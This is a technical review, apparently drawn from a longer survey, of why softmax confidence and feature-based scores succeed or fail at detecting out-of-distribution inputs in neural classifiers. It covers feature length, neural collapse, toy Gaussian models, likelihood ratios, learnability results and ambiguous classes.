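The effect appears to be stronger in deeper networks. Pearce and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of convolutional layers on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and used the other dataset as the OOD data. As they added layers, accuracy soon stopped improving, but the AUROC for detecting OOD images kept rising. They suggest that deeper layers detect patterns that span larger parts of an image, and that unfamiliar images are less likely to contain these patterns.

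This is also why two-dimensional plots of classifiers can be misleading. With only two input coordinates, a network has few patterns to extract. The easiest way to make an unusual input is then to scale up a familiar one, which raises confidence, but unfamiliar photographs are rarely just brighter versions of training photographs.

### A simplified formula

Pearce and colleagues combined the two parts of their explanation in one formula. It uses the feature length $\lVert z \rVert$ and the cosine $c$ between the features and the nearest class vector:

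$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\, e^{-\lVert z \rVert \left(\frac{1}{K-1} + c\right)}}$$

With ten classes, a feature length of 10 and a cosine of 1, confidence is 0.9999. Halving only the length lowers it to 0.97, halving only the cosine lowers it to 0.98, and halving both lowers it to about 0.70. An input whose feature is both short and in an unusual direction is therefore much easier to detect than an input with only one of these properties. At a length of zero, confidence is 0.1, the minimum for ten classes.

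The formula also shows how the mechanism can fail. With a length of 20 and a cosine of 0.5, confidence is 0.99996, higher than for the typical familiar input above. A large enough length offsets the unusual direction, as it does far out along a ray.

Pearce and colleagues meant the formula to aid intuition and knowingly gave up some accuracy. They assumed evenly spaced class vectors and a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ to all but the nearest. But the cosines to evenly spaced class vectors must add up to zero, so the second assumption holds exactly only when $c = 1$. In the example with a length of 5 and a cosine of 0.5, the highest confidence possible with evenly spaced vectors is 0.64, not the 0.70 that the formula gives.

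The formula's error is larger for feature vectors that lie between two classes. With ten evenly spaced classes, a feature vector halfway between two class vectors has a cosine of 0.67 to each. If its length is 5, the softmax gives each of the two classes a probability of 0.47, but the formula gives a confidence of 0.84. The formula is therefore reasonably accurate for images that match no class well, but not for images that match two classes equally.

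### Do unfamiliar images always have shorter features?

Later work supports, with exceptions, the idea that unfamiliar inputs often produce weak responses. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on increasingly unusual inputs, mostly examples of covariate shift such as rotated digits and noisy photographs of cars. As the inputs became more unusual, the networks' predictions tended to approach a constant.

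This constant was close to the best prediction possible without looking at the input. For a classifier, the best such prediction is each class's share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, every class gets a probability of 0.1, the lowest possible confidence. But if one class makes up 95% of the training data, the same tendency would give unfamiliar inputs a confidence of 0.95. Weak responses should therefore be less useful for detection when the classes are very unequal in size.

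Kang and colleagues traced the effect through the layers. The weights of the later layers respond mainly to a few directions in feature space. Features of training inputs lie mostly along these directions, but features of unusual inputs do so less, so each layer passes on a weaker signal and the biases end up largely determining the output. They also proved that in very deep and wide ReLU networks, the output is small if the features at any layer lie outside a single narrow direction. It is a hypothesis that real OOD features lie outside it, though this fits their measurements. Their theory covers only inputs of length 1, so it does not conflict with the theorem about rays. They also found exceptions to the effect, including adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead a network.

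More recent results on feature length are mixed. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that, in well-trained classifiers, the average, maximum and spread of most features' activations are larger for in-distribution images than for OOD images. But *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined a range of ImageNet classifiers and concluded that OOD features are not shorter in general. It argued that earlier evidence for shorter OOD features came mostly from simple networks trained for unusually long. In some of the newer networks, feature length varied greatly between known classes and even within them, which would make it a less reliable sign of unfamiliarity.

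Some of their observations still fit the 2021 explanation. Images of a single colour often produced short features, as did many of the OOD images they gave to a network called SwinV2. They treated this as a problem because they were studying the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the average features of each known class, and short features made OOD images look familiar by that measure in SwinV2. But short features would also lower softmax confidence, so they can help softmax confidence detect OOD images even when they make the Mahalanobis distance less reliable.

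Feature length is also a weak signal for OOD images that resemble the known classes. A network trained on cats and dogs has learned to detect fur and ears, so it may respond strongly to a wolf. *GEODE* (2026) found that the feature lengths of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images overlapped in an ordinary ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The gap between the two groups was 0.32, compared with 1.04 after training that sets target lengths for OOD features.

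### Neural collapse

The even arrangement of classes that Pearce and colleagues studied is closely related to neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020 and that appears when training continues after a network fits its training data well. *MahaVar* (2026) lists its four properties: the features of each class shrink towards their average, the class averages become evenly spaced around their common centre, the class vectors line up with these averages, and the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest average.

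Neural collapse could make detection easier. It tightens the clusters, which enlarges the valid OOD region, as in the earlier example with two standard deviations. It also gives the known classes feature vectors of similar length (*BootOOD*, 2025), so an unusually short one should be easier to notice. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that an earlier study by Harun and colleagues controlled the amount of collapse during training and found that more collapse improved detection.

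Other evidence suggests that collapse can harm detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that detection got worse with CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls the features of each class together. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse concentrates features in the directions that separate the known classes, which causes networks to miss simple geometric differences. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites an earlier study by Haas and colleagues as evidence that features close to collapse harm detection, while *Don't Collapse Your Features* cites the same study for a method that brings on collapse early and improves detection.

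The disagreement probably arises because collapse makes the known classes more compact but also discards information that does not help to separate them, some of which might have revealed an unfamiliar image. If so, whether collapse helps would depend on the OOD images and the detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best detectors varied with the degree of collapse. Across four groups of networks, the correlation between differences in collapse and differences in detector ranking ranged from 0.37 to 0.70. In three of these groups, the single measurement most closely related to the ranking was how evenly spaced the class vectors were. These correlations do not establish that collapse causes the ranking to change, or show whether it improves detection overall.

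### Why softmax confidence fails

Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much each possible cause contributes to detection errors. One is saturation, where so many confidences round to exactly 1 that a computer cannot rank them. Another is extrapolation, where an OOD image lands in a region of even higher confidence than the training data. Ambiguity between known classes also leads to errors, because it gives some familiar images low confidence and shrinks the valid OOD region.

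The remaining cause is feature overlap, where the network gives known and unknown images the same final-layer features. In one example, a network trained on three types of clothing consistently gave MNIST digits the features of ankle boots and labelled them as boots with high confidence. No score computed from those features could separate the digits from the boots.

To estimate the contributions, they trained a ResNet18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD data. They compared predictive entropy with a density score, which fits a mixture of normal distributions to the training features and flags inputs with improbable features. The density score can detect an extrapolated image that lies outside the training clusters, so they attributed its advantage over entropy to extrapolation and ambiguity together. They attributed the remaining gap between the density score and a perfect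 AUROC to feature overlap.

| Training dataset | Accuracy | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Points lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Points lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.5% | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 96.4% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
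| Mean | | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Small discrepancies in the table come from rounding, but the published table also contains two errors. It lists the overlap for CIFAR-10 as 0.7 points. The correct value is 10.7, which is 100 minus the density AUROC of 89.3 and is the value needed to get the published mean of 7.4. In the caption, Pearce and colleagues call saturation the dominant cause, but it accounts for 0.0 points in all five of these tasks, and elsewhere in the paper they correctly name feature overlap.

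On average, feature overlap caused more errors than extrapolation and ambiguity combined, but this varied by dataset. Overlap was the larger cause for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-100 alone accounted for almost half of the total. Extrapolation and ambiguity mattered much more for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A better score computed from the same features could correct most of the errors on Fashion-MNIST but few of those on CIFAR-100.

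The estimates also depend on how well the density score works. If the fitted distributions describe the training features poorly, some errors that a better score could avoid count as feature overlap. But the researchers tuned the density score to maximise its AUROC in these tests, which may have made the overlap look smaller than it would be in normal use. The split between 4.2 and 7.4 points is therefore approximate, and it cannot show how much of the 4.2 comes from extrapolation alone.

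Networks first trained on a large general dataset made far fewer errors. Pearce and colleagues took a different image classifier, EfficientNetB1, pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further on five small datasets: satellite images, tissue samples from bowel cancer, pets, flowers and bean leaves. As before, each dataset's OOD images came from the other four. The mean AUROC was 99.0% for softmax confidence, 99.5% for entropy and 100.0% for density after rounding, so almost no feature overlap remained. The lowest result for softmax confidence was 96.8%, on bean leaves.

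Pearce and colleagues credit the broader features that a network learns from a large dataset. This is plausible because features that can describe many kinds of objects are less likely to be similar for a flower and a satellite image. But the two sets of tests also used different network types and different images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of earlier training. For example, it may be easier to tell pets from tissue samples than CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images.

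### Limits of the 2021 explanation

Both sets of tests used known classes with little ambiguity and OOD images from unrelated datasets. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that softmax confidence may work less well under other conditions, and they did not test adversarial inputs or whether the probabilities are well calibrated. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, likewise read the findings as supporting softmax confidence only where the risks are low.

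Two results from Mukhoti and colleagues (2021), which Pearce and colleagues discuss, suggest how much these conditions matter. Softmax confidence from a CIFAR-10 classifier detected house numbers with an AUROC of 93.0%, but its AUROC was 88.1% for CIFAR-100 images, which are more similar to CIFAR-10. For a digit classifier trained on data that included many deliberately ambiguous digits, the AUROC for detecting clothing was 84%, while Pearce and colleagues got about 94% with ordinary digits. Pearce and colleagues accept that softmax confidence cannot separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, and recommend checking a classifier's training and test accuracy for signs of ambiguity before relying on its softmax confidence.

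## When can known and unknown inputs be separated at all?

Softmax confidence can fail to detect unknown inputs because nothing distinguishes them from known ones. It can also fail when another score would separate the two easily. A small model, made up here for illustration, shows how these two failures differ.

### A model with two known classes

Suppose every input is a single number $x$. Two known classes, A and B, are equally common and follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, respectively. The unknown inputs follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance 1.

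The best possible classifier puts its decision boundary at $x = 0$ and gives class A a probability of $\sigma(2\mu x)$, so its confidence grows with $|x|$. The AUROC is the probability that a known input $X$ gets higher confidence than an unknown input $U$, which is $P(|X| > |U|)$. Classes A and B have the same distribution of $|x|$, so we can assume that $X$ comes from class A.

The condition $|X| > |U|$ is the same as $X^2 - U^2 > 0$, or

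$$(X - U)(X + U) > 0$$

This holds when the difference and the sum have the same sign. Both are normal with variance 2, and their means are $\mu - m$ and $\mu + m$. Their covariance is the variance of $X$ minus the variance of $U$, which is zero, and for normal variables like these a covariance of zero means independence. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The difference is positive with probability $a$ and the sum with probability $b$, where

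$$a = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - m}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad b = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu + m}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The two have the same sign if both are positive or both are negative, so

$$\text{AUROC} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

First suppose $m = 0$, so the unknown inputs are centred on the decision boundary. This is the best case for a detector based on confidence.

| $\mu$ | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC of confidence |
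|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.97 |

The unknown inputs are the same in every row, and only the positions of the known classes change, yet detection goes from almost useless to almost perfect. When the known classes overlap heavily, many known inputs also lie near the boundary, so an uncertain prediction is weak evidence that an input is unfamiliar.

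No other score could do better here. The best possible score is the likelihood ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x \mid \text{ID})$, which compares how common an input is among unknown and known inputs. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking inputs by this ratio gives the highest detection rate at every rate of false alarms. For $m = 0$ the ratio is

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} = \frac{e^{\mu^2/2}}{\cosh(\mu x)}$$

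It falls as $|x|$ grows, so it ranks inputs exactly as confidence does. Therefore, with $\mu = 1$, no detector that uses only $x$ can exceed an AUROC of 0.64.

The result changes when the unknown inputs move away from the boundary. The next table compares confidence with the likelihood ratio for known classes fixed at $\mu = 2$, where the classifier is 97.7% accurate.

| Mean of unknown inputs, $m$ | AUROC of confidence | Best possible AUROC |
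|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.96 |

At $m = 2$, the unknown inputs have the same distribution as class A, and confidence is no better than chance. Even the best detector reaches only 0.75, because it can separate the unknown inputs from class B but not from class A. At $m = 4$, the unknown inputs lie on the far side of class A, where the classifier is more confident than on most of its training data. Confidence therefore ranks almost every pair in the wrong order, although known and unknown inputs are easier to separate than at $m = 0$.

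Subtracting one half from the formula for the AUROC gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(2a-1)(2b-1)$, which is positive exactly when $m$ lies between $-\mu$ and $\mu$. Confidence therefore beats chance only when the unknown inputs are centred between the two known classes. Moving the known classes apart widens this interval and can raise the AUROC. For unknown inputs centred at $m = 2$, the AUROC is 0.25 with $\mu = 1$, 0.50 with $\mu = 2$, 0.76 with $\mu = 3$ and 0.92 with $\mu = 4$.

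### Information that classification does not need

Every input now has a second coordinate, $x_2$, independent of the first. In both known classes, $x_2$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but for unknown inputs its mean is 100. Both $\mu$ and $m$ stay at 2, so the first coordinate does not separate class A from the unknown inputs.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of class A is

$$p(A \mid x_1, x_2) = \frac{p(x_1 \mid A)\,p(x_2)}{p(x_1 \mid A)\,p(x_2) + p(x_1 \mid B)\,p(x_2)} = \sigma(2\mu x_1)$$

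The factor $p(x_2)$ cancels because it is the same for both classes, so the ideal classifier ignores $x_2$ and the AUROC of its confidence is still 0.50. A model that estimates the density of the known inputs would detect almost every unknown input, because an $x_2$ value near 100 is about 100 standard deviations from anything in the training data.

More training data would not solve this problem, because it would only bring a trained classifier closer to the ideal one, which gives $x_2$ no weight.

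*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that raises the question of whether a classifier should detect out-of-distribution inputs. Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, follow a standard normal distribution, and the label is the sign of $x_1$, with a small chance that noise flips it. The most accurate decision rule is $\text{sign}(x_1)$. The input $(1, 1000)$ is far outside the training data, but this rule gives it the same label as $(1, 0)$.

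Whether that is a mistake depends on what $x_2$ measures. If the features come from a patient's medical record, an extreme value probably matters and a detector should flag it. If $x_2$ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it. The training labels are the same in both cases, so they do not determine whether ignoring $x_2$ is a mistake.

In this example, confidence would not help detect unusual values of $x_1$ either. If noise flips 5% of the labels everywhere, the ideal classifier has a confidence of 0.95 on every input, so the AUROC is 0.50 for any unknown inputs.

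Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that a neural network's feature extractor can discard whatever does not improve accuracy, which can leave known and unknown inputs with overlapping features. They call this "feature collapse". Discarding information can even improve accuracy, since a photograph classifier should give the same answer wherever an object appears in the frame. Forcing a network to respond to every change in its input makes unknown inputs easier to detect, but it also makes the network respond to changes that are irrelevant to the label.

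### Evidence from trained networks

Li and colleagues' central argument against using classifiers as detectors is that training a network only on cars and trucks does not require it to learn how they differ from dogs. They do not claim that unfamiliar inputs are inherently hard to recognise, since a system trained to tell dogs from cars and trucks could do so easily.

Their argument covers both logit-based scores, such as softmax confidence, and feature-based scores. Logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits, and feature-based scores measure distance from the features of the training data. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution, so both kinds of score can be wrong even when the network has learned its task perfectly.

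To test the argument, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. In a plot of the features, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. A network can distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs.

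The plot shows only the two directions in which the features varied most, so known and unknown inputs could still differ in some other direction. The Mahalanobis distance uses all directions, but it can miss a small difference among many irrelevant ones. This detector's failure therefore suggests that the features overlap but does not prove it.

Confidence can fail to separate known from unknown inputs even when the unknown inputs do not resemble a known class. In a second test, a LeNet-5 trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two groups.

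Larger classifiers have the same problem with some classes. For networks trained on ImageNet, every logit-based score that Li and colleagues tested performed about as well as chance on the "Striped" class of Textures, a collection of photographs of patterns and surfaces. The networks assigned high confidence to many striped images. ImageNet contains zebras and tigers, so the networks may use stripes to recognise known classes, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

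"Striped" is a single class chosen because it failed, so it is weak evidence of how often failures occur. A broader test covered 14 ImageNet classifiers and three OOD datasets: Textures, the plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes from the larger ImageNet collection that do not overlap with the usual 1,000. Softmax confidence had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, meaning that about two thirds of the OOD images were wrongly accepted as familiar.

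Li and colleagues got even worse results on text with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the OOD data were sentence pairs based on image captions, the FPR@95 was 95% to 96%, about what random guessing would give. But these pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so this is covariate shift, and accepting them may be the right response. For the other OOD dataset, which came from a question-answering task, the FPR@95 is 83% to 88% in the published table but above 92% in the accompanying text.

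All of these errors involve unknown inputs with low uncertainty. The second half of their argument is about the opposite error, high uncertainty on known inputs, such as ImageNet photographs that show several objects.

### How much do the features contain?

A detector may fail because known and OOD inputs have overlapping features or because it uses the features badly. Li and colleagues tried to separate these causes with what they call an oracle, a linear classifier trained to distinguish known from OOD images by their features. They took the features from four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and two vision transformers, and tested the oracle on images it had not seen.

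The oracle has a large advantage over an actual detector, which has no OOD examples to learn from. Even so, the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder OOD datasets. Li and colleagues treat the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as irreducible error, which no detector using the same features can avoid.

This holds only approximately, because a linear classifier can miss differences that other scores detect. In the one-dimensional model with $\mu = 2$ and $m = 0$, the known classes lie on either side of the unknown inputs. A linear score can only rank inputs from left to right, so its AUROC is 0.50, while confidence reaches 0.86. A network's features have hundreds of dimensions, which gives a linear classifier many more directions along which to separate the inputs, but its error is still an estimate and not a strict limit.

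In the second part of the test, Li and colleagues looked at features that do contain the difference. They used both known and OOD images to reduce these features to between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

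The useful directions depended on the OOD data. In one vision transformer, keeping the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist images considerably worse. The network's features could help detect images from all three datasets to some extent, but choosing the right features would require knowing which unknown images to expect.

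### The ratio that a detector needs

The underlying reason is that the likelihood ratio has two parts, and the training data contain information about only one of them. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set out what an ideal detector would calculate. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is unknown, the probability that an input $x$ is unknown is

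$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{\pi\, p(x \mid \text{OOD}) + (1-\pi)\, p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

This probability increases with the likelihood ratio, so both rank inputs in the same order for any value of $\pi$. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC on every task exactly when they rank inputs identically, so the likelihood ratio alone is enough for ideal detection.

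An ideal classifier learns something else. The distribution of known inputs and their labels is a product of two factors:

$$p(x, y \mid \text{ID}) = p(x \mid \text{ID})\; p(y \mid x, \text{ID})$$

Classification requires the second factor, the probability of each label given the input, while detection requires the first factor and $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$, about which the training data provide no information. We can change the first factor arbitrarily, for instance by making some inputs a thousand times rarer, without changing the ideal classifier's output on any input.

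A density model estimates the first factor and flags inputs for which it is low. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that this implicitly assumes every possible input is equally common among the unknown ones, since ranking inputs by density is then the same as ranking them by the likelihood ratio. For images, this means treating the unknown inputs as uniform random noise. They argue that learning to tell photographs from noise provides little useful information about photographs of other classes.

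The assumption also depends on how we describe the inputs. Suppose the known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If we record the square of each number instead, the density becomes highest near 0, so inputs there look the most typical. The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because the change affects its numerator and denominator equally.

Even a perfect density model can be a worse detector than a wrong one. Li and colleagues give an example in which known inputs are normal with mean 0 and unknown inputs are normal with mean 2, both with variance 1. A density model with the correct mean flags inputs far from 0 on either side, and by the formula above its AUROC is 0.86. A model whose mean is wrongly set extremely far to the left flags only large inputs. Its AUROC is 0.92, the maximum for these two distributions, because the unknown inputs happen to be centred to the right of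 the known ones.

They found a similar pattern in the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The worse they made a density model fit the known features, the better it detected ImageNet-OOD. Poor density models are not generally better detectors, though. If the unknown inputs in the example had a mean of −2, the same wrong model would rank almost every pair in the wrong order.

### When no learner can succeed

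A detector might still work if we could rule out enough possibilities for the unknown inputs. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies how much we need to rule out. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), covers error rates and the AUROC.

In their framework, a learner receives examples from the known classes only and returns a detector. Detection is learnable if some learner's detector approaches the best available one as the number of examples grows, for every allowed combination of known and unknown distributions. This requirement is demanding because the same learner must work for all the combinations.

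Fang and colleagues prove that no learner can meet it if every combination is possible, apart from trivial cases in which there is only one way to divide the inputs. The reason is overlap between known and unknown inputs. Let $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ be a detector $h$'s error on known inputs, $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ its error on unknown inputs, and $\alpha$ the share of inputs that are unknown. A necessary condition for learnability is that

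$$\min_h \left[(1-\alpha) R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\right] = (1-\alpha) \min_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \min_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

for every $\alpha$ below 1. (Where no detector attains the minimum, the condition uses the value that detectors can approach.) In words, a detector must be able to do as well on both kinds of input together as separate detectors could do on each.

Suppose known inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and unknown inputs from 1 to 3. The right-hand side is zero, because accepting everything avoids all errors on known inputs and flagging everything avoids all errors on unknown ones. But any detector makes some errors between 1 and 2, where the two ranges overlap. The best detector accepts inputs in this region if 10% of all inputs are unknown, and flags them if 90% are. The training examples look the same in both cases, so the learner can't determine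 whether to accept or flag these inputs.

The AUROC does not depend on the share of unknown inputs, but it does depend on where those inputs are, which the learner does not know. In the earlier model with $\mu = 2$, ranking inputs by confidence gives an AUROC of 0.86 for unknown inputs at 0 and 0.08 for unknown inputs at 4. Reversing the ranking gives 0.14 and 0.92. The known classes are the same for both locations, so a learner that sees only known inputs cannot tell which ranking to use.

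Fang and colleagues also proved that learning can fail without overlap, when no input could be both known and unknown. Their proof requires the detector to come from a family of limited complexity, as most neural networks do. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that learning is impossible in this case even without that restriction, and even if the learner can determine how many examples to collect.

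A finite set of examples is compatible with too many possibilities for where known inputs lie. Suppose all the known examples so far lie between 0 and 1. Known inputs might fill the whole interval, in which case a detector should accept everything in it. They might also occupy a vast number of tiny pieces of the interval, with unknown inputs in the gaps. Both explanations can remain possible however many examples the learner collects before stopping.

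Fang and colleagues found that when known and unknown inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable for fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each. That allows about $10^{7398}$ images, so a guarantee that depends on this number being finite has little practical value.

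Stronger assumptions about the data give more useful results. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of success. In the weaker kind, the learner eventually finds a good detector, but we may not be able to predict how many examples it will need. In the stronger kind, we can state in advance how many examples are enough.

| Assumption about known and unknown inputs | Can a learner succeed? | Can we fix the number of examples in advance? |
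|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least a given width separates them | Yes | Yes, if the region of known inputs has a limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly at a limited rate | Yes | Yes, if the region of known inputs has a limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the region of known inputs has no dents or holes | Not with two or more dimensions | No |
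| The same, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No |

The detector for the second row accepts every input within 0.1 of a training example and flags the rest. If the gap is wider than 0.1, no input that close to a known example can be unknown, so the detector never accepts an unknown input. With training examples at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, it accepts inputs from 0.1 to 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 1.0. As the learner collects more examples, the detector flags fewer and fewer known inputs.

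This detector uses distances to the training data, not the decision boundary between the known classes, so the theory supports detection under reasonable assumptions but not detection by softmax confidence in particular. The detector can also need an enormous number of examples, because the number of small balls needed to fill a region grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This makes it impractical for raw images. It could work on a network's features, which have fewer dimensions, but only if the network preserves the gap between known and unknown inputs instead of giving them overlapping features.

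Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice than the impossibility results imply because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and because a theorem covering all possible cases reflects the worst one. Fang and colleagues similarly expect detection to be learnable when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style, but they warn against expecting any single method to work everywhere.

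Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, study networks that compare an image with written class names and flag it if even the best match is poor. If the average best-match score is sufficiently higher for known images than for unknown ones, they can guarantee that some threshold works. If the gap is too small, any threshold that keeps the known images also accepts unknown ones at nearly the same guaranteed rate. They prove that the gap becomes too small when the features of known and unknown images are strongly similar. Their guarantees use only the averages and spreads of the scores, so when the gap is small the guarantee fails, but actual detection may still be somewhat better.

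### Do networks learn more than their task requires?

One reply to Li and colleagues is that real networks are not ideal classifiers. An ideal classifier for cats and dogs may ignore everything except the difference between them, but nothing forces a trained network to discard the rest. The argument from the training objective shows that a network need not learn what detection requires, but the network might still learn it.

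Part of the evidence supports this reply. Using the ImageNet classifiers' features, the oracle could detect more OOD images than any of the existing methods, although the classifiers were never trained to detect them. The low feature overlap that Pearce and colleagues found in networks pretrained on ImageNet also supports it. Li and colleagues accept that training on varied data tends to produce a wide range of features and usually improves detection, but they maintain that larger models, Bayesian methods and training on OOD examples do not solve the basic problem.

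The variety of the known classes probably matters. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks can work with far fewer features than one that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of objects. The failure in the dog test is real, but the conditions made it likely, so we should not expect every classifier to do as badly.

Extra features help softmax confidence separate known from unknown inputs only if they affect the logits. Confidence depends on the differences between $K$ logits, so it can vary along at most $K - 1$ independent directions in feature space. A ResNet-18 has 512 final-layer features. With three known classes, its confidence depends on two directions, and changes in the other 510 don't affect it. With 1,000 classes, it can in principle depend on all 512. A score based on feature distances can use every direction in both cases, but irrelevant directions also affect it.

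Li and colleagues' comparison of 54 classifiers suggests that the content of earlier training can matter a lot. Among the most accurate classifiers, some were far better than others at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, despite having almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. The better ones had first been trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. They had learned features that the 1,000-class task did not strictly require, and these made softmax confidence a much better detector. But they had probably learned these features from the same classes that the test treated as unknown.

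## What happens when the known classes are hard to tell apart?

When the known classes are hard to tell apart, softmax confidence usually becomes worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A well-fitted classifier should be uncertain wherever its classes overlap, so on a hard task it will be uncertain about many familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input that also makes it uncertain is then hard to distinguish from them. In the model with two normally distributed classes, the AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.54 as the known classes moved closer together.

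### Difficulty and the range of confidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Its average confidence on familiar inputs then equals its accuracy, so it is 0.98 at 98% accuracy and 0.60 at 60%. With two classes, confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so at 60% accuracy the average for unfamiliar inputs can be at most 0.10 lower than the average for familiar ones. Detection could still be perfect if every unfamiliar input got exactly 0.5 and every familiar input got more, but in practice scores vary within both groups, and a gap this small leaves a lot of overlap.

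Often only some of the familiar inputs are ambiguous. Even a small share of ambiguous inputs can make a detector much worse at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar inputs, while lowering its AUROC only slightly. Suppose 90% of familiar inputs are clear and always get higher confidence than unfamiliar inputs, while the other 10% are ambiguous and have the same distribution of confidence as unfamiliar inputs. The overall AUROC is the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by group size, or 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. But to accept 95% of familiar inputs, the threshold has to accept half of the ambiguous ones, so it also accepts half of the unfamiliar ones. The FPR@95 is therefore 50%, although it would be 0% without the ambiguous inputs.

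### Photographs with several correct labels

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many show objects from several of its 1,000 classes. To find these photographs, Li and colleagues used annotations from an earlier project in which people had marked every label that fits each image. They then measured the uncertainty of four networks trained on ImageNet and of DINOv2, a much larger network pretrained on images from the internet. With every uncertainty score they used, average uncertainty was significantly higher for photographs with several correct labels than for other ImageNet photographs.

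When they compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6, so the familiar photograph got the higher uncertainty in roughly four out of ten pairs. A detector would do better on ImageNet as a whole, because these are the hardest familiar images. But ImageNet-OOD is difficult even when all of ImageNet is the familiar data. Softmax confidence then accepted between 56% and 83% of ImageNet-OOD images as familiar at the 95% threshold, depending on the network.

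Part of this ambiguity comes from the rule that each image has only one label. Softmax probabilities must sum to one, so a photograph of a cup and a spoon may get about 0.5 for each, even if the network recognises both objects perfectly. A classifier that gave each label a separate probability could be confident about both. This change would not help with a blurred photograph that could show either a cup or a bowl.

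### Deliberately ambiguous digits

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) created Dirty-MNIST in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* to study ambiguity under controlled conditions. The dataset combines ordinary handwritten digits with ambiguous ones that have several plausible labels. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), which reuses the dataset, describes how to make the ambiguous digits. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them, encodes two digits. Decoding a blend of their codes produces an image that resembles both.

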